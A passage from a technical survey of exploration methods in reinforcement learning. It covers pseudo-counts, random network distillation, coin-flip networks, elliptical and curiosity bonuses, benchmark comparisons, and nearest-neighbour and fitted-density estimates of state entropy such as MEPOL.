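Whitney and colleagues describe how this slows exploration. An agent that updates its policy only between episodes may find the most novel state and stay there for the rest of the episode, even though the bonus has already fallen. Replay buffers, which store past experience for reuse, make this worse if they also store the bonus from when the experience was collected. After 100 visits to a cell, for example, the current bonus is 0.10, but the average of the 100 stored bonuses is 0.19. The bonus also biases the final policy because,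 as long as it is above zero, the agent is maximising something other than the task reward.

They therefore trained two policies on the same data. The task policy, trained with soft actor-critic, learns only from the task reward. The exploration policy learns only from the bonus, which the program recalculates from the latest counts at every update. This policy can learn fast and roughly because nobody will use it after training. To choose an action, the agent draws 64 candidates from the task policy and picks one at random, favouring those that the exploration policy rates highly. The agent thus tends to try the most novel of the actions that look reasonable for the task.

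The exploration policy also starts with optimistic value estimates. Where the count is zero, the program gives an action the value of an endless series of new states, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. As the count grows, the learned value gradually replaces this optimistic one.

Whitney and colleagues compared their two-policy method with soft actor-critic, both alone and with an ordinary bonus. They used four standard simulated control tasks and a harder version of each, in which the agent started further from success or earned reward less often. In the harder walking task, for example, the robot started on the floor. The ordinary bonus made learning much worse on two of the standard tasks and no better on the others. On the harder versions, it helped in two cases and hurt in two. The two-policy method never did worse than soft actor-critic alone and learned much faster on the harder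 versions. Separate value functions for task and bonus did not help when a single policy maximised their sum.

It is not always the best strategy. In a corridor with a very small goal near the start, soft actor-critic found the goal sooner by moving at random. Separating the policies keeps the bonus out of the task policy, but it does not make training any safer, because the agent still follows the bonus while it collects data.

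Schenke and Wallscheid avoid the bonus, arguing that the bias it causes is hardly acceptable when controlling industrial machines. Instead, they use the kernel density to start each episode in the state that the machine has visited least. The designer can exclude dangerous regions from the possible starting states. But the method requires a way to put the machine into the chosen starting state, and for real equipment they assume that a simple controller can already do this.

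A count also doesn't measure whether a state is useful. In *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025) used pseudo-counts as a baseline for simulated robots that had to reach many different goals. They object that pseudo-count bonuses reward the agent for visiting every under-explored state, including those that are not goals.

### Neighbour counts and reachable goals

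*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, September 2026) presents a pseudo-count that takes little compute to look up. The agent stores every state it visits, together with the number of stored states within a fixed radius, including itself. When the agent visits a new state, the program finds the stored states within that radius, sets the new state's count to their number plus one, and adds one to each of their counts. Suppose the stored states are 0, 0.1 and 0.5 and the radius is 0.12. The first two have a count of 2 and the third has a count of 1. After a visit to 0.05, the new state and its two neighbours each have a count of 3, and 0.5 still has a count of 1.

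Looking up a count takes the same short time however many states the agent has stored. Adding a state requires comparing it with every stored one, so the total work still grows with the square of the length of the run. The lookup saves time when the agent has to compare many states at once, because scoring 256 candidates with a kernel estimate would take 256 times as many distance calculations as adding one state.

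The radius is the only setting, and the same value has to work for dimensions measured in metres and in radians. So the program divides each dimension by the spread of the middle half of its data, which a few distant excursions do not distort. Once the spread settles, the program fixes it and recalculates every count. If the scale kept changing, two old states could become neighbours without the program updating their counts.

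Yang and colleagues use the count to choose goals, not to add a bonus to the reward. The agent draws 256 candidates from the states it has stored and picks the one with the highest

V(s, g) / n(g)

where n(g) is the pseudo-count of goal g and V(s, g) is a learned estimate of how quickly the agent can get there from its current state s. If the agent can reach the goal in t steps, V is γ^t. If it cannot reach it at all, V is zero, and so is the score. With γ = 0.99, a goal with half the count of another is worth choosing if it is less than 69 steps further away. The agent chooses again when it reaches the goal, or when V falls below its value at the time of choosing, which suggests that something has gone wrong. Reaching a given goal always earns the same reward, so the policy does not have to chase a shrinking bonus.

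To test the pseudo-counts, Yang and colleagues compared them with counts on a grid of 50 cells per dimension. On the same data, the pseudo-counts preserved the shape of the visited region, such as the corridors of a maze. Agents that trained with them covered the space nearly as well as agents that used the grid, except when the radius was too small and most states had no neighbours. In one narrow maze, the pseudo-counts led to faster coverage. The grid is itself an approximation, so the test shows that the two methods agree but not how accurate either is. In an eight-dimensional version of a moon-landing task, where a grid was useless, only the largest radius they tried worked adequately, which was an early sign that these estimates weaken as dimensions are added.

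Over 13 other tasks with 20 runs each, the method's typical coverage, averaged over training, was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two earlier methods that measured novelty by the disagreement between several value networks reached 0.79 and 0.74, and random actions reached 0.40. The method needed both reachability and novelty to choose goals well. An agent that considered only reachability hardly explored, because the easiest state to reach is the one it is already in. In the two grid worlds where the reachable states were known, an agent that considered only novelty chose unreachable goals about eight times as often as one that considered both.

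A goal the agent can reach may still be unsafe. V(s, g) measures whether the agent can get to a goal, not whether it can get back, and one of the test environments contains a room the agent can enter but never leave. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the score ignores the states the agent passes through on the way. For the point robot, a rarely visited goal in the far corner is 20 steps away through the hazard and 26 around it. Because V rewards speed, the detour would lower the score by about 6%, so the robot would learn to drive through the hazard.

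## How can a trained network stand in for a visit count?

A neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so training it on one state also changes its output for neighbouring states. It can therefore pool visits to similar states without the designer setting a cell width, bandwidth or radius, but the designer has less control than with a kernel or a grid over which states count as alike. Random network distillation and coin-flip networks use this generalisation to score novelty without estimating a density.

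### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND) in 2018. It uses two networks that both take the state as input. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes. The predictor network g trains on the states the agent visits and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the squared error

i(s) = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary and serves only as something for the predictor to learn. The predictor cannot match that output for a state until it has trained on that state or similar ones. The agent does not have to store its past states, and the computation per step stays the same however long the agent runs.

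To check that the error measures novelty, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits. Most of the images were zeros, which represented familiar states, and the rest showed one other digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had smaller errors on new images of it.

Prediction error can also come from sources other than a lack of data. The target may be random, the predictor may be unable to represent it, or training may fail to find the best predictor. RND removes the first two sources because its target is a fixed function that the predictor can represent, but its error still depends on how well training works.

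The bonus also depends on the scale of the inputs. If they vary very little, the frozen target cannot adapt, so its output would be nearly constant and the predictor would learn it almost at once. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract the running mean from each input dimension, divide by the running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of the returns it produces. This keeps the bonus on a consistent scale, but its size then indicates only how novel a state is compared with others.

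When they estimated future bonuses, they included those from after the end of an episode, because they thought that losing all future bonuses at "game over" would make the agent too cautious. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained this way found more rooms. In one recorded episode, the bonus often rose sharply when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. An agent that dies in a game loses only the time needed to play back to the same point, but a robot that crashes may need repairs, and counting bonuses past the end of an episode gives it less reason to avoid the crash.

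### How fast the error falls

Each training step moves the predictor's output closer to the target's, so the error tends to fall with repeated visits. If the predictor kept a separate output for each state, and each visit closed a tenth of the remaining gap, the squared error after n visits would be 0.81ⁿ of its starting value, or 12% after ten visits and less than a billionth after 100. If each visit closed only a hundredth of the gap, 13% would remain after 100 visits. In both cases, a count-based bonus of 1/√n would have fallen to 10% after 100 visits.

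A real predictor shares its weights between states, so training on one state also changes the error on others. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, worked out how this happens in infinitely wide networks. How much the error at a state falls depends on how similar the network's gradients at that state are to its gradients at the training states. This similarity, called the neural tangent kernel, plays the same role as the kernel in a kernel count, but it comes from the network's architecture.

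If RND's predictor is trained to completion, its error reaches zero on every training state, and neither a state visited once nor one visited a thousand times gets a bonus. RND gives rare states a larger bonus than common ones only because its predictor is never fully trained, so the bonus depends on the learning rate, the size of the network and the order of the data.

Experiments show the same problem. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, tracked the RND bonus at five states as visits increased and found that it differed considerably between states with equal counts. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the RND bonus on images of a 42 × 42 grid world. Its values scattered widely around the count-based bonus and fell faster than 1/√n at high counts.

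### Unvisited states that look familiar

A predictor may also match the target's output in places the agent has never been. Burda and colleagues concluded from their digit test that standard training does not generalise this far. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a simple counterexample in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*. When they trained RND on points around a circle, the error was about as low in the empty middle as on the circle itself.

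A point robot that had driven all the way round its hazard might therefore get little bonus for going inside. That would keep it out of danger, but only by accident, because it would get just as little bonus for reaching an unvisited goal in the same place.

Zanger and colleagues' theory suggests that ensembles have the same weakness. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the RND error has the same distribution as the variance among separately trained networks. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that an ensemble of ten networks did lose its uncertainty between clusters of training points, as did a method that added ordinary random networks to the trained ones.

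Jeong and colleagues trace the problem to the match between target and predictor. The two usually have the same architecture, so the random target contains little of the fine variation that the predictor finds hard to learn. They replace each output of the target with

√2 · cos(ω · x + b)

where b is a random phase and ω is a vector of random frequencies with typical size 1/α. On average, the target's values at two points a distance r apart have a correlation of exp(−r²/(2α²)). With α = 0.1, this is 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 and only 0.01 at 0.3, so knowing the target at one point hardly helps to predict it at the other. They report better performance than standard RND on Atari games and simulated robot-arm tasks. However, the formula is the same as that of the kernel count, with α as the bandwidth, so the designer once again has to decide how far a visit's influence extends.

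Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that a similar random function kept the uncertainty high between clusters. They also found that a policy trained on such a shrinking bonus can lose its ability to adapt. In a U-shaped maze, more and more of its neurons became inactive until exploration stalled. Regularly mixing new random weights into the exploration networks prevented this and greatly increased coverage.

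### Coin-flip networks

Lobel and colleagues wanted a network whose output would fall at a known rate. Each time the agent visits a state, the program draws a vector of d random values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and stores it with the state. It then trains a network f to predict the vector from the state, using squared error as the loss.

If the agent has visited the same state n times, the network has n different answers to learn for one input. The output that minimises the squared error is their average. For one component, with flips c₁ to c_n, this is

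z = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n) / n

The average of z over chance is zero, but its square is usually positive. Squaring the sum gives n terms of the form cᵢ², each equal to 1, and products cᵢcⱼ of different flips, which average zero because the flips are independent. Therefore

E[z²] = (1/n²) · n = 1/n

The program averages the square over all d components and takes the root, which gives the bonus

√( ‖f(s)‖² / d ) ≈ 1/√n

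For n = 4, the flips add up to +4 or −4 with probability 1/8, to +2 or −2 with probability 1/2, and to 0 with probability 3/8. The squared averages are 1, 0.25 and 0 respectively, so their mean is 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. This equals 1/n, as expected, and the bonus is 0.5.

With few components, chance can distort the estimate. The variance of z² is 2/n² − 2/n³, and averaging over d components divides it by d. The typical error of the estimated 1/n, as a fraction of its true value, is therefore

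√( 2(1 − 1/n) / d ) ≈ √(2/d)

Lobel and colleagues used d = 20 components, which gives a relative error in 1/n of about 32% when n is large and 27% when n = 4. Taking the square root roughly halves the relative error, so the bonus after four visits typically lies between 0.43 and 0.56. Using 200 components would reduce the error in 1/n to 10%, but more visits do not reduce it. After a single visit there is no error, because every squared flip is 1.

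Any random values with mean 0 and variance 1 would give the same average, but Lobel and colleagues prove that coin flips give the smallest error.

The derivation assumes that states recur exactly and that the network learns the averages perfectly. In a continuous space, a perfect learner would memorise a separate vector for each state and give every state a bonus of 1. Coin-flip networks produce useful pseudo-counts in continuous spaces only because a network of limited size and training time averages over similar states.

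This generalisation can also fail when a state is very different from the training data. The network's output then tends to be close to zero, which wrongly implies a very high count. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. They also train more often on states that seem rare or have only recently entered the memory. Both changes made the bonuses more accurate.

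The method must keep records for a long time, because a state eventually looks new again after the program deletes its records. For Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues kept 20 million entries and reserved 160 GB of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments. Their agent also learns from stored bonuses that are out of date, the problem Whitney and colleagues described. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) applies the same remedy to RND by recalculating the bonus at each update.

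Fang and colleagues combine the two ideas in random distribution distillation. Their target output varies randomly around a known mean, with variance σ². After n visits, an ideal predictor's squared distance from that mean averages σ²/n. When σ is close to zero, the method becomes RND. But they use the squared distance as the bonus, rather than its square root, so the bonus falls as 1/n, which is too fast for a guarantee under Kolter and Ng's proof.

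### Elliptical bonuses

An elliptical bonus describes each state by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ, and measures how much of the agent's experience points in the same direction. It is

b(s) = √( φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ ), with Σ = λI + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φ_nφ_nᵀ

where φ₁ to φ_n are the features of past visits, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that makes Σ invertible.

Suppose there are finitely many states and φ is one-hot, meaning that it has a 1 in the position for the current state and 0 everywhere else. Each visit then adds 1 to a single entry on the diagonal of Σ. For a state with N visits, that entry is N + λ, so the bonus is

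b(s) = 1/√(N + λ)

With four visits and a very small λ, this is 0.5 again. With other features, a visit to one state can also lower the bonus of others. If the agent has visited a state with features (1, 0) 100 times and one with features (0, 1) once, their bonuses are about 0.1 and 1. A state with features (0.6, 0.8) gets √(0.36/100 + 0.64/1), or about 0.80, because its larger component is in the less-visited direction. All feature vectors with the same bonus lie on an ellipse, hence the name.

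Lobel and colleagues show that if a coin-flip network is linear, its expected squared output is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ with λ = 0. A coin-flip network therefore extends the elliptical bonus to features it learns. The elliptical bonus needs no random draws, but it depends heavily on the choice of φ. If φ is the robot's position measured from its starting corner, and two points lie in the same direction from that corner, the one twice as far away gets twice the bonus, even if the agent has visited both equally often.

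E3B, which Henaff and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns φ by training a network to infer which action led from one observation to the next. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), E3B uses the squared form of the bonus and resets Σ at the start of every episode. The bonus therefore rewards variety within an episode, even if the agent visited the same states in every earlier one.

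### Bonuses that predict the next state

Curiosity methods also give a bonus for prediction errors, but they predict what will happen next. The best known is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017. One of its networks turns observations into features, and another predicts the features of the next state from those of the current state and the action. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction.

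ICM's second network is a learned model that predicts the next state, so ICM is not model-free, even if the agent never plans with that model. E3B's feature network predicts the action instead, so it is not such a model. Predicting the next state can also attract the agent to noise, because the prediction error may never fall where outcomes are random.

### Comparative tests

Researchers often test a new bonus with a different learning algorithm or more training than competing bonuses had. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They gave the same Atari agent density-based pseudo-counts, ICM or RND, tuned each version on Montezuma's Revenge and trained it for 200 million frames. They compared these versions with an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions.

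On Montezuma's Revenge, the random-action agent did poorly, while agents with bonuses regularly scored 2,500 points and the one using the oldest kind of pseudo-count reached 5,000. But on five of six hard-to-explore games, the bonuses did no better than random actions. On easier games, RND and ICM did not help, and pseudo-counts usually hurt. The RND agent lacked some of the other techniques in the original paper, such as carrying the bonus across episodes. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) likewise found that RND and ICM can hinder learning when the task reward is frequent.

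For continuous control, Lobel and colleagues added coin-flip or RND bonuses to soft actor-critic and ran each combination nine times per task. They made the rewards sparse and removed random starting positions that could have made exploration unnecessary. For each group of tasks, they chose each method's bonus weight from four candidates. On nine tasks in which a simulated Fetch robot arm pushes, slides or lifts an object, both bonuses outperformed soft actor-critic alone. The coin-flip bonus outperformed RND on six of the nine and tied on one. The coin-flip bonus also did best on four of five other tasks, with the largest gains in steering a four-legged robot through a maze and moving a ball with a robot hand. Soft actor-critic alone never found a reward on either task.

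Fang and colleagues also used sparse-reward tasks, with a simulated Adroit hand and the Fetch arm, and ran each method five times per task. The table shows average returns for soft actor-critic (SAC), RND, a version of RND with several random targets, and their own method, random distribution distillation.

| Task | SAC | RND | RND, several targets | Random distribution distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
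| Hand: pen | 125 | 1,925 | 3,892 | 4,011 |
| Hand: door | 68 | 123 | 1,921 | 1,934 |
| Hand: hammer | 1,276 | 6,522 | 10,234 | 13,221 |
| Hand: relocate | 5 | 24 | 54 | 64 |
| Arm: reach | 157 | 69 | 100 | 198 |
| Arm: push | 0 | 0 | 122 | 192 |
| Arm: slide | 1 | 5 | 127 | 148 |
| Arm: pick and place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In Fang and colleagues' tests, RND did worse than soft actor-critic at reaching and never succeeded at pushing, although it had helped on every Fetch task in Lobel and colleagues' tests. This may be because Fang and colleagues used the same settings for all tasks, while Lobel and colleagues tuned the bonus weight for each group of tasks. Fang and colleagues did not test coin-flip networks, so their results can't be used to judge whether RND or coin-flip networks are the better count-like method.

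*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compares more kinds of bonus, but all its agents are model-based. Joseph and colleagues trained policies without any task reward, on imagined sequences of about 15 steps from a learned model, and measured how much the agents explored. They ran each method five times on each of 12 tasks, six of them in continuous control. In a maze for a four-legged robot, agents using RND or E3B never got beyond the initial region, while those using ICM or bonuses based on disagreement between several learned models went much further. On a task with various objects to manipulate, RND was among the first to reach full coverage. E3B came last overall, which Joseph and colleagues attribute to the imagined sequences having too few steps for a within-episode bonus to be of much use. E3B might do better in a model-free agent, which learns from real episodes of hundreds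 of steps.

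## How is the entropy of the visited states estimated from samples?

Counts and novelty networks score one state at a time, and even coverage comes only as a by-product. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, made coverage itself the objective. Their agent has no task reward and maximises the entropy of its occupancy measure ρ,

H(ρ) = −E[ ln ρ(s) ]

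where E averages over the states that the agent visits.

On the square floor, let ρ be the share of time that the robot spends in each of the 100 cells. If the robot covers all the cells evenly, the entropy of ρ is ln 100, or 4.61. If it stays in a quarter of them, the entropy is at most ln 25, or 3.22. A robot that avoids the 20 hazardous cells can still reach ln 80, or 4.38, so avoiding the hazard lowers the maximum by only 0.22. Without a cost constraint, however, the objective still favours the robot that spends a fifth of its time in the hazard.

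When the floor isn't divided into cells, ρ is a density and the entropy can be negative. An even spread over the whole floor has an entropy of 0, and one over a quarter of it has an entropy of −1.39. The difference between these two entropies is the same as with cells.

### Why entropy is not an ordinary reward

The ordinary return per step is the sum of ρ(s) · r(s) over all states, where the reward r(s) is fixed. Entropy replaces r(s) with −ln ρ(s), which changes with the policy. If a robot can divide its time between two rooms, staying in one room is always among the best policies under a fixed reward, because the reward either favours one room or rates them equally. But staying in one room gives zero entropy, and the maximum, ln 2, requires spending half the time in each. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) notes that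 the lack of a fixed reward rules out methods based on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into an immediate reward and the value of what follows.

Using the gradient of the entropy avoids this problem. A small increase in ρ(s) changes the entropy at the rate −ln ρ(s) − 1. The −1 is the same for every state, so it does not affect which policy is best. If the program estimates ρ and then holds it fixed for a while, any standard algorithm can use −ln ρ(s) as an ordinary reward. The robot earns 2.30 for each visit to a cell where it spends 10% of its time, and 4.61 for each visit to a cell where it spends 1%.

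An agent trained fully on this temporary reward would favor rarely visited states too much. If the robot spends 90% of its time in the left room and 10% in the right, the rewards are 0.11 and 2.30. The best policy for these rewards is to stay in the right room, which reduces the entropy to zero. Hazan and colleagues therefore keep the old policies and add the new one to the mixture with a small weight. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy at random and follows it throughout. With a weight of 0.1 for the new policy, the time in the left room falls to 81% and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.49. The program then estimates ρ again and repeats the process.

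These small steps lead towards the maximum because entropy is concave in ρ, which means the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture's entropy comes within any chosen distance of the maximum if each density estimate and each training round is accurate enough. Because −ln ρ(s) is infinite where the agent has never been, they add a small constant inside the logarithm. The number of rounds in their bound then grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

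Estimating ρ is the hard part in continuous control. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, Hazan and colleagues reduced the 29 state dimensions to seven: the robot's two position coordinates and five random combinations of the rest. They divided each of the seven into bins and counted visits. Their objective was closely related to entropy and compared ρ with an even distribution. The robot reached more distinct positions as the mixture grew. But the bins formed about 194 million cells, and each estimate of ρ used 100,000 steps, so almost all the cells were empty.

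### From distances to entropy

The nearest-neighbour estimator uses the distances between neighbouring samples, which are small where the density is high, so it needs neither cells nor a density model.

Take N visited states with p dimensions each, and choose a small whole number k. For each state sᵢ, measure the distance Rᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius around sᵢ has the volume

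Vᵢ = C_p · Rᵢ^p, with C_p = π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)

Here π is the number 3.14…, not the policy, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. C_p is 2 in one dimension (where the ball is an interval), 3.14 in two and 4.19 in three.

The ball reaches k of the other samples, so it contains a share of about k/N of the visits. Dividing this share by the volume gives the local density:

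ρ̂(sᵢ) = k / (N · Vᵢ)

Since entropy is the average of −ln ρ, a first estimate is the average of −ln ρ̂ over the samples. This estimate is too low because each ball ends exactly at a sample. With k = 1 and many samples, for example, the probability inside a ball averages 1/N, but its logarithm averages −ln N − 0.577. The size of this error depends only on k and N, because they alone determine how the probability inside the ball varies, as *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) explains. One correction therefore works for any density:

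Ĥ = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln( k / (N · Vᵢ) ) + ln k − ψ(k)

The digamma function ψ(k) is lower than ln k, but the gap shrinks as k grows. The correction, ln k − ψ(k), is 0.577 for k = 1, 0.130 for k = 4 and 0.051 for k = 10. Kozachenko and Leonenko proposed this kind of estimator in 1987. Their version, as *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) gives it, also replaces ln N with ψ(N), which matters only when there are few samples.

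The derivation in *Estimating Mutual Information* assumes that the density is constant within each ball. This assumption often fails near a wall, where part of the ball covers space that the robot cannot enter. The ball's volume is then too large, which makes the entropy estimate too high.

The table shows the calculation for two sets of five points on a line, with k = 1. In each set, every point is the same distance from its nearest neighbour.

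| Positions | R | V | Density ρ̂ | −ln ρ̂ | Ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.86, 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 5 | −1.61 | −1.03 |

The clumped points are ten times closer to their nearest neighbours, so their estimate is lower by ln 10, or 2.30. The individual values are unreliable with so few points. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0, but the estimate for the evenly spaced points is 1.27. Five random draws from that distribution would usually include some closer pairs, which would lower the estimate. The estimates also depend on k. With k = 2, they are 0.55 for the evenly spaced points and −0.32 for the clumped ones. The gap shrinks to 0.87 because the second neighbour of each of the two points on the right is in the other clump, much farther away.

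### Duplicate states and the practical bonus

If two samples coincide and k = 1, the distance between them is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so a single pair of duplicates makes the whole estimate minus infinity. Duplicates are common because the point robot starts every episode in the same corner, and a robot stuck against a wall may record the same state many times.

Liu and Abbeel turned the estimator into an exploration bonus that avoids this problem in *Behavior From the Void* (2021). They left out the constants that are the same for every state, averaged the distances to all k neighbours for stability, and added a constant inside the logarithm. With that constant set to 1, as in *APS* (2021), the bonus is

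i(s) = ln( 1 + (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖ )

where z is an encoding of the state by a neural network and the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours. A state whose neighbours are all duplicates earns exactly 0. The published formulas also raise each distance to the power of the number of dimensions, but Suttle, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025), in *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, follow earlier practice in leaving out the power for numerical stability.

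Adding 1 also makes the bonus depend on the units. With a plain logarithm, changing from metres to centimetres adds the same amount to every bonus. With the added 1, average distances of 0.02 and 0.2 metres earn bonuses of 0.02 and 0.18, a ratio of about nine. The same distances in centimetres earn 1.10 and 3.04, a ratio of less than three. The scale of the encoding therefore affects how strongly the agent prefers remote states. The encoder does not have to be trained. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) uses a fixed random network.

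*APS* takes the neighbours from a batch of stored experience, much of which earlier policies may have collected. The bonus then measures how unusual a state is in the agent's history, much as a visit count does, rather than how evenly the current policy spreads its visits.

### MEPOL

In 2021, Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli presented MEPOL (Maximum Entropy Policy Optimization) in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*. This model-free algorithm applies the estimator to the current policy alone and learns a single policy instead of a mixture.

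The agent first runs its policy for a batch of episodes of T steps and stores the N states it visits. The program then has to find out how a small change to the policy would alter the entropy. Running every candidate policy would take too many steps, so the program reweights the old samples. If the agent reached state sᵢ by a certain series of actions, the weight of that state is

wᵢ ∝ product over those actions of π′(a|s) / π(a|s)

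where π is the policy that collected the data and π′ is the candidate. The program scales the weights to add up to 1. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next are the same under both policies, so they cancel out, and the agent does not have to know them.

In the entropy estimate, the total weight Wᵢ of the k neighbours takes the place of their share k/N:

Ĥ(π′) = −Σᵢ (Wᵢ/k) · ln( Wᵢ / Vᵢ ) + ln k − ψ(k)

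If the two policies are the same, every weight is 1/N and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise, states that the candidate policy would visit more often get larger weights. The estimate changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, so the program can follow its gradient without collecting new data.

The weights become unreliable when the policies differ too much. Suppose the old policy moves left or right with equal probability and the candidate moves right with probability 0.6. If the agent reached a state by moving right ten times, the state's weight before scaling is (0.6/0.5)¹⁰, or about 6.2. After 100 such moves the weight is about 83 million, so a single sample could dominate the estimate. If the candidate moves right with probability 0.51, the weight after 100 moves is only about 7.2. Mutti and colleagues prove that the reweighted estimate becomes unbiased as the number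 of samples grows, but its variance can be large when the policies are far apart.

MEPOL therefore keeps each candidate within a trust region around the old policy. It measures how far the state distribution has moved by

D = (1/N) · Σᵢ ln( (k/N) / Wᵢ )

which is zero when nothing has changed. The program takes gradient steps until D exceeds a threshold, then discards the samples and collects new ones with the updated policy.

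Mutti and colleagues compared MEPOL with random actions and with MaxEnt, their version of Hazan and colleagues' method, over eight runs per task. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, and Humanoid is a simulated two-legged robot with 47 state dimensions. The table shows the entropy over a two-dimensional grid, the measure Hazan and colleagues used.

| Task | Training samples | MEPOL | MaxEnt | Random actions |
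|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 5 million | 4.31 | 3.36 | 1.98 |
| Ant | 20 million | 3.67 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Humanoid | 20 million | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The difference on Ant is large, since an entropy of about 3.67 corresponds to an even spread over 39 cells, and an entropy of about 1.92 to an even spread over seven. But the comparison does not directly test the method that Hazan and colleagues described, because Mutti and colleagues drew a new policy from the MaxEnt mixture at every step instead of once per episode. They report that drawing once per episode, the usual way, did worse.

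MEPOL estimated and maximised entropy over only seven of Ant's 29 state dimensions and 24 of Humanoid's 47, although the policies received the full state. Mutti and colleagues say they chose these subsets to get reliable, easily interpreted behaviour, not because the method could not handle more dimensions.

The number of steps per episode, T, also affects what the agent learns. In a four-room environment, a policy trained on 200-step episodes concentrated on places that were easy to reach and covered the rooms poorly when it ran for longer. For Humanoid in an open space, policies trained on short episodes kept exploring well in longer ones.

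The trained policies were also tested as starting points for tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, such as turning an upside-down Ant onto its feet. Trust region policy optimisation learned these tasks much better from a MEPOL policy than from a random one. Starting from a MEPOL policy, it also beat soft actor-critic and agents with curiosity or pseudo-count bonuses, all of which started from scratch. The MEPOL policy succeeded at the Ant task without further training. However, training the MEPOL policies had already taken up to 20 million steps of exploration. For two of the harder tasks, the main results also came from policies trained to spread out over spatial coordinates only, which suited those tasks.

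The theory behind MEPOL assumes that each policy eventually settles into a long-run pattern of state visits that does not depend on where it starts. This rules out states that the agent cannot leave, so the assumption fails for a robot that can break itself.

### Fitting a density by maximum likelihood

The alternative to measuring distances is to fit a formula for the density. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, choose a family of distributions p_ω with m adjustable parameters ω, such as a mixture of Gaussians whose means and spreads come from a neural network. They then pick the parameters that make the visited states most probable:

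maximise (1/N) · Σᵢ ln p_ω(sᵢ)

For the entropy objective, the reward for one policy update is −ln p_ω(s), where p_ω is the fitted density. The agent then collects new states, and the program refits the density. The method is model-free, and the fitted density can score any state without a search through stored samples.

This works only if the family can represent where the agent has been. Suppose we fit a single Gaussian to each set of five points in the earlier table. This gives an entropy of 0.16 for the evenly spaced points and 0.42 for the clumped ones, which reverses the correct ranking. For the clumped points, the Gaussian is centred at 0.42, in the gap between the clumps. The temporary reward there is −0.08, compared with 0.25 in the middle of the left clump, so the agent would get less reward for entering unvisited space than for staying where it was. A mixture of two Gaussians would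 avoid this mistake.

Barakat and colleagues prove that, if the true occupancy measure belongs to the family and the samples are independent, the total error of the fitted distribution is at most about

6 · √( 12 · m · ln(2BN/δ) / N )

with probability 1 − δ. The constant B depends on the family. The bound contains the number of parameters but not the number of states, which is why the method could work in spaces too large for counting. The bound is loose, though. With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and only ten parameters, it takes about 8.5 million samples to guarantee an error below 0.1.

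Their experiments are about imitating an expert's state distribution, not entropy. In grid worlds, counting did reasonably well with 100 states but fell well behind the fitted density with 1,000 and 10,000 states. These results support the density estimates but do not show that they produce good exploration. Wolf and colleagues later used maximum-likelihood estimates to maximise entropy under constraints in two continuous-control tasks.

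### Other definitions of even coverage

Since 2025, researchers have changed the definition of entropy, combined it with task rewards and extended it to groups of policies. Suttle and colleagues use behavioural entropy, which first distorts each probability p with a function from behavioural economics:

w(p) = exp( −b · (−ln p)^κ )

and then adds up −w(p) · ln w(p). With κ = 1 and b = 1, this is ordinary entropy. Other values of κ change how much rare states count. On a floor of 100 cells, with b set so that a share of 1% stays the same, κ = 0.5 makes a share of 0.1% count as 0.36% and a share of 10% count as 3.9%. With κ = 2, the same shares count as 0.003% and 32%. An even spread is still the best possible, but the agent gains different amounts for different improvements on the way there.

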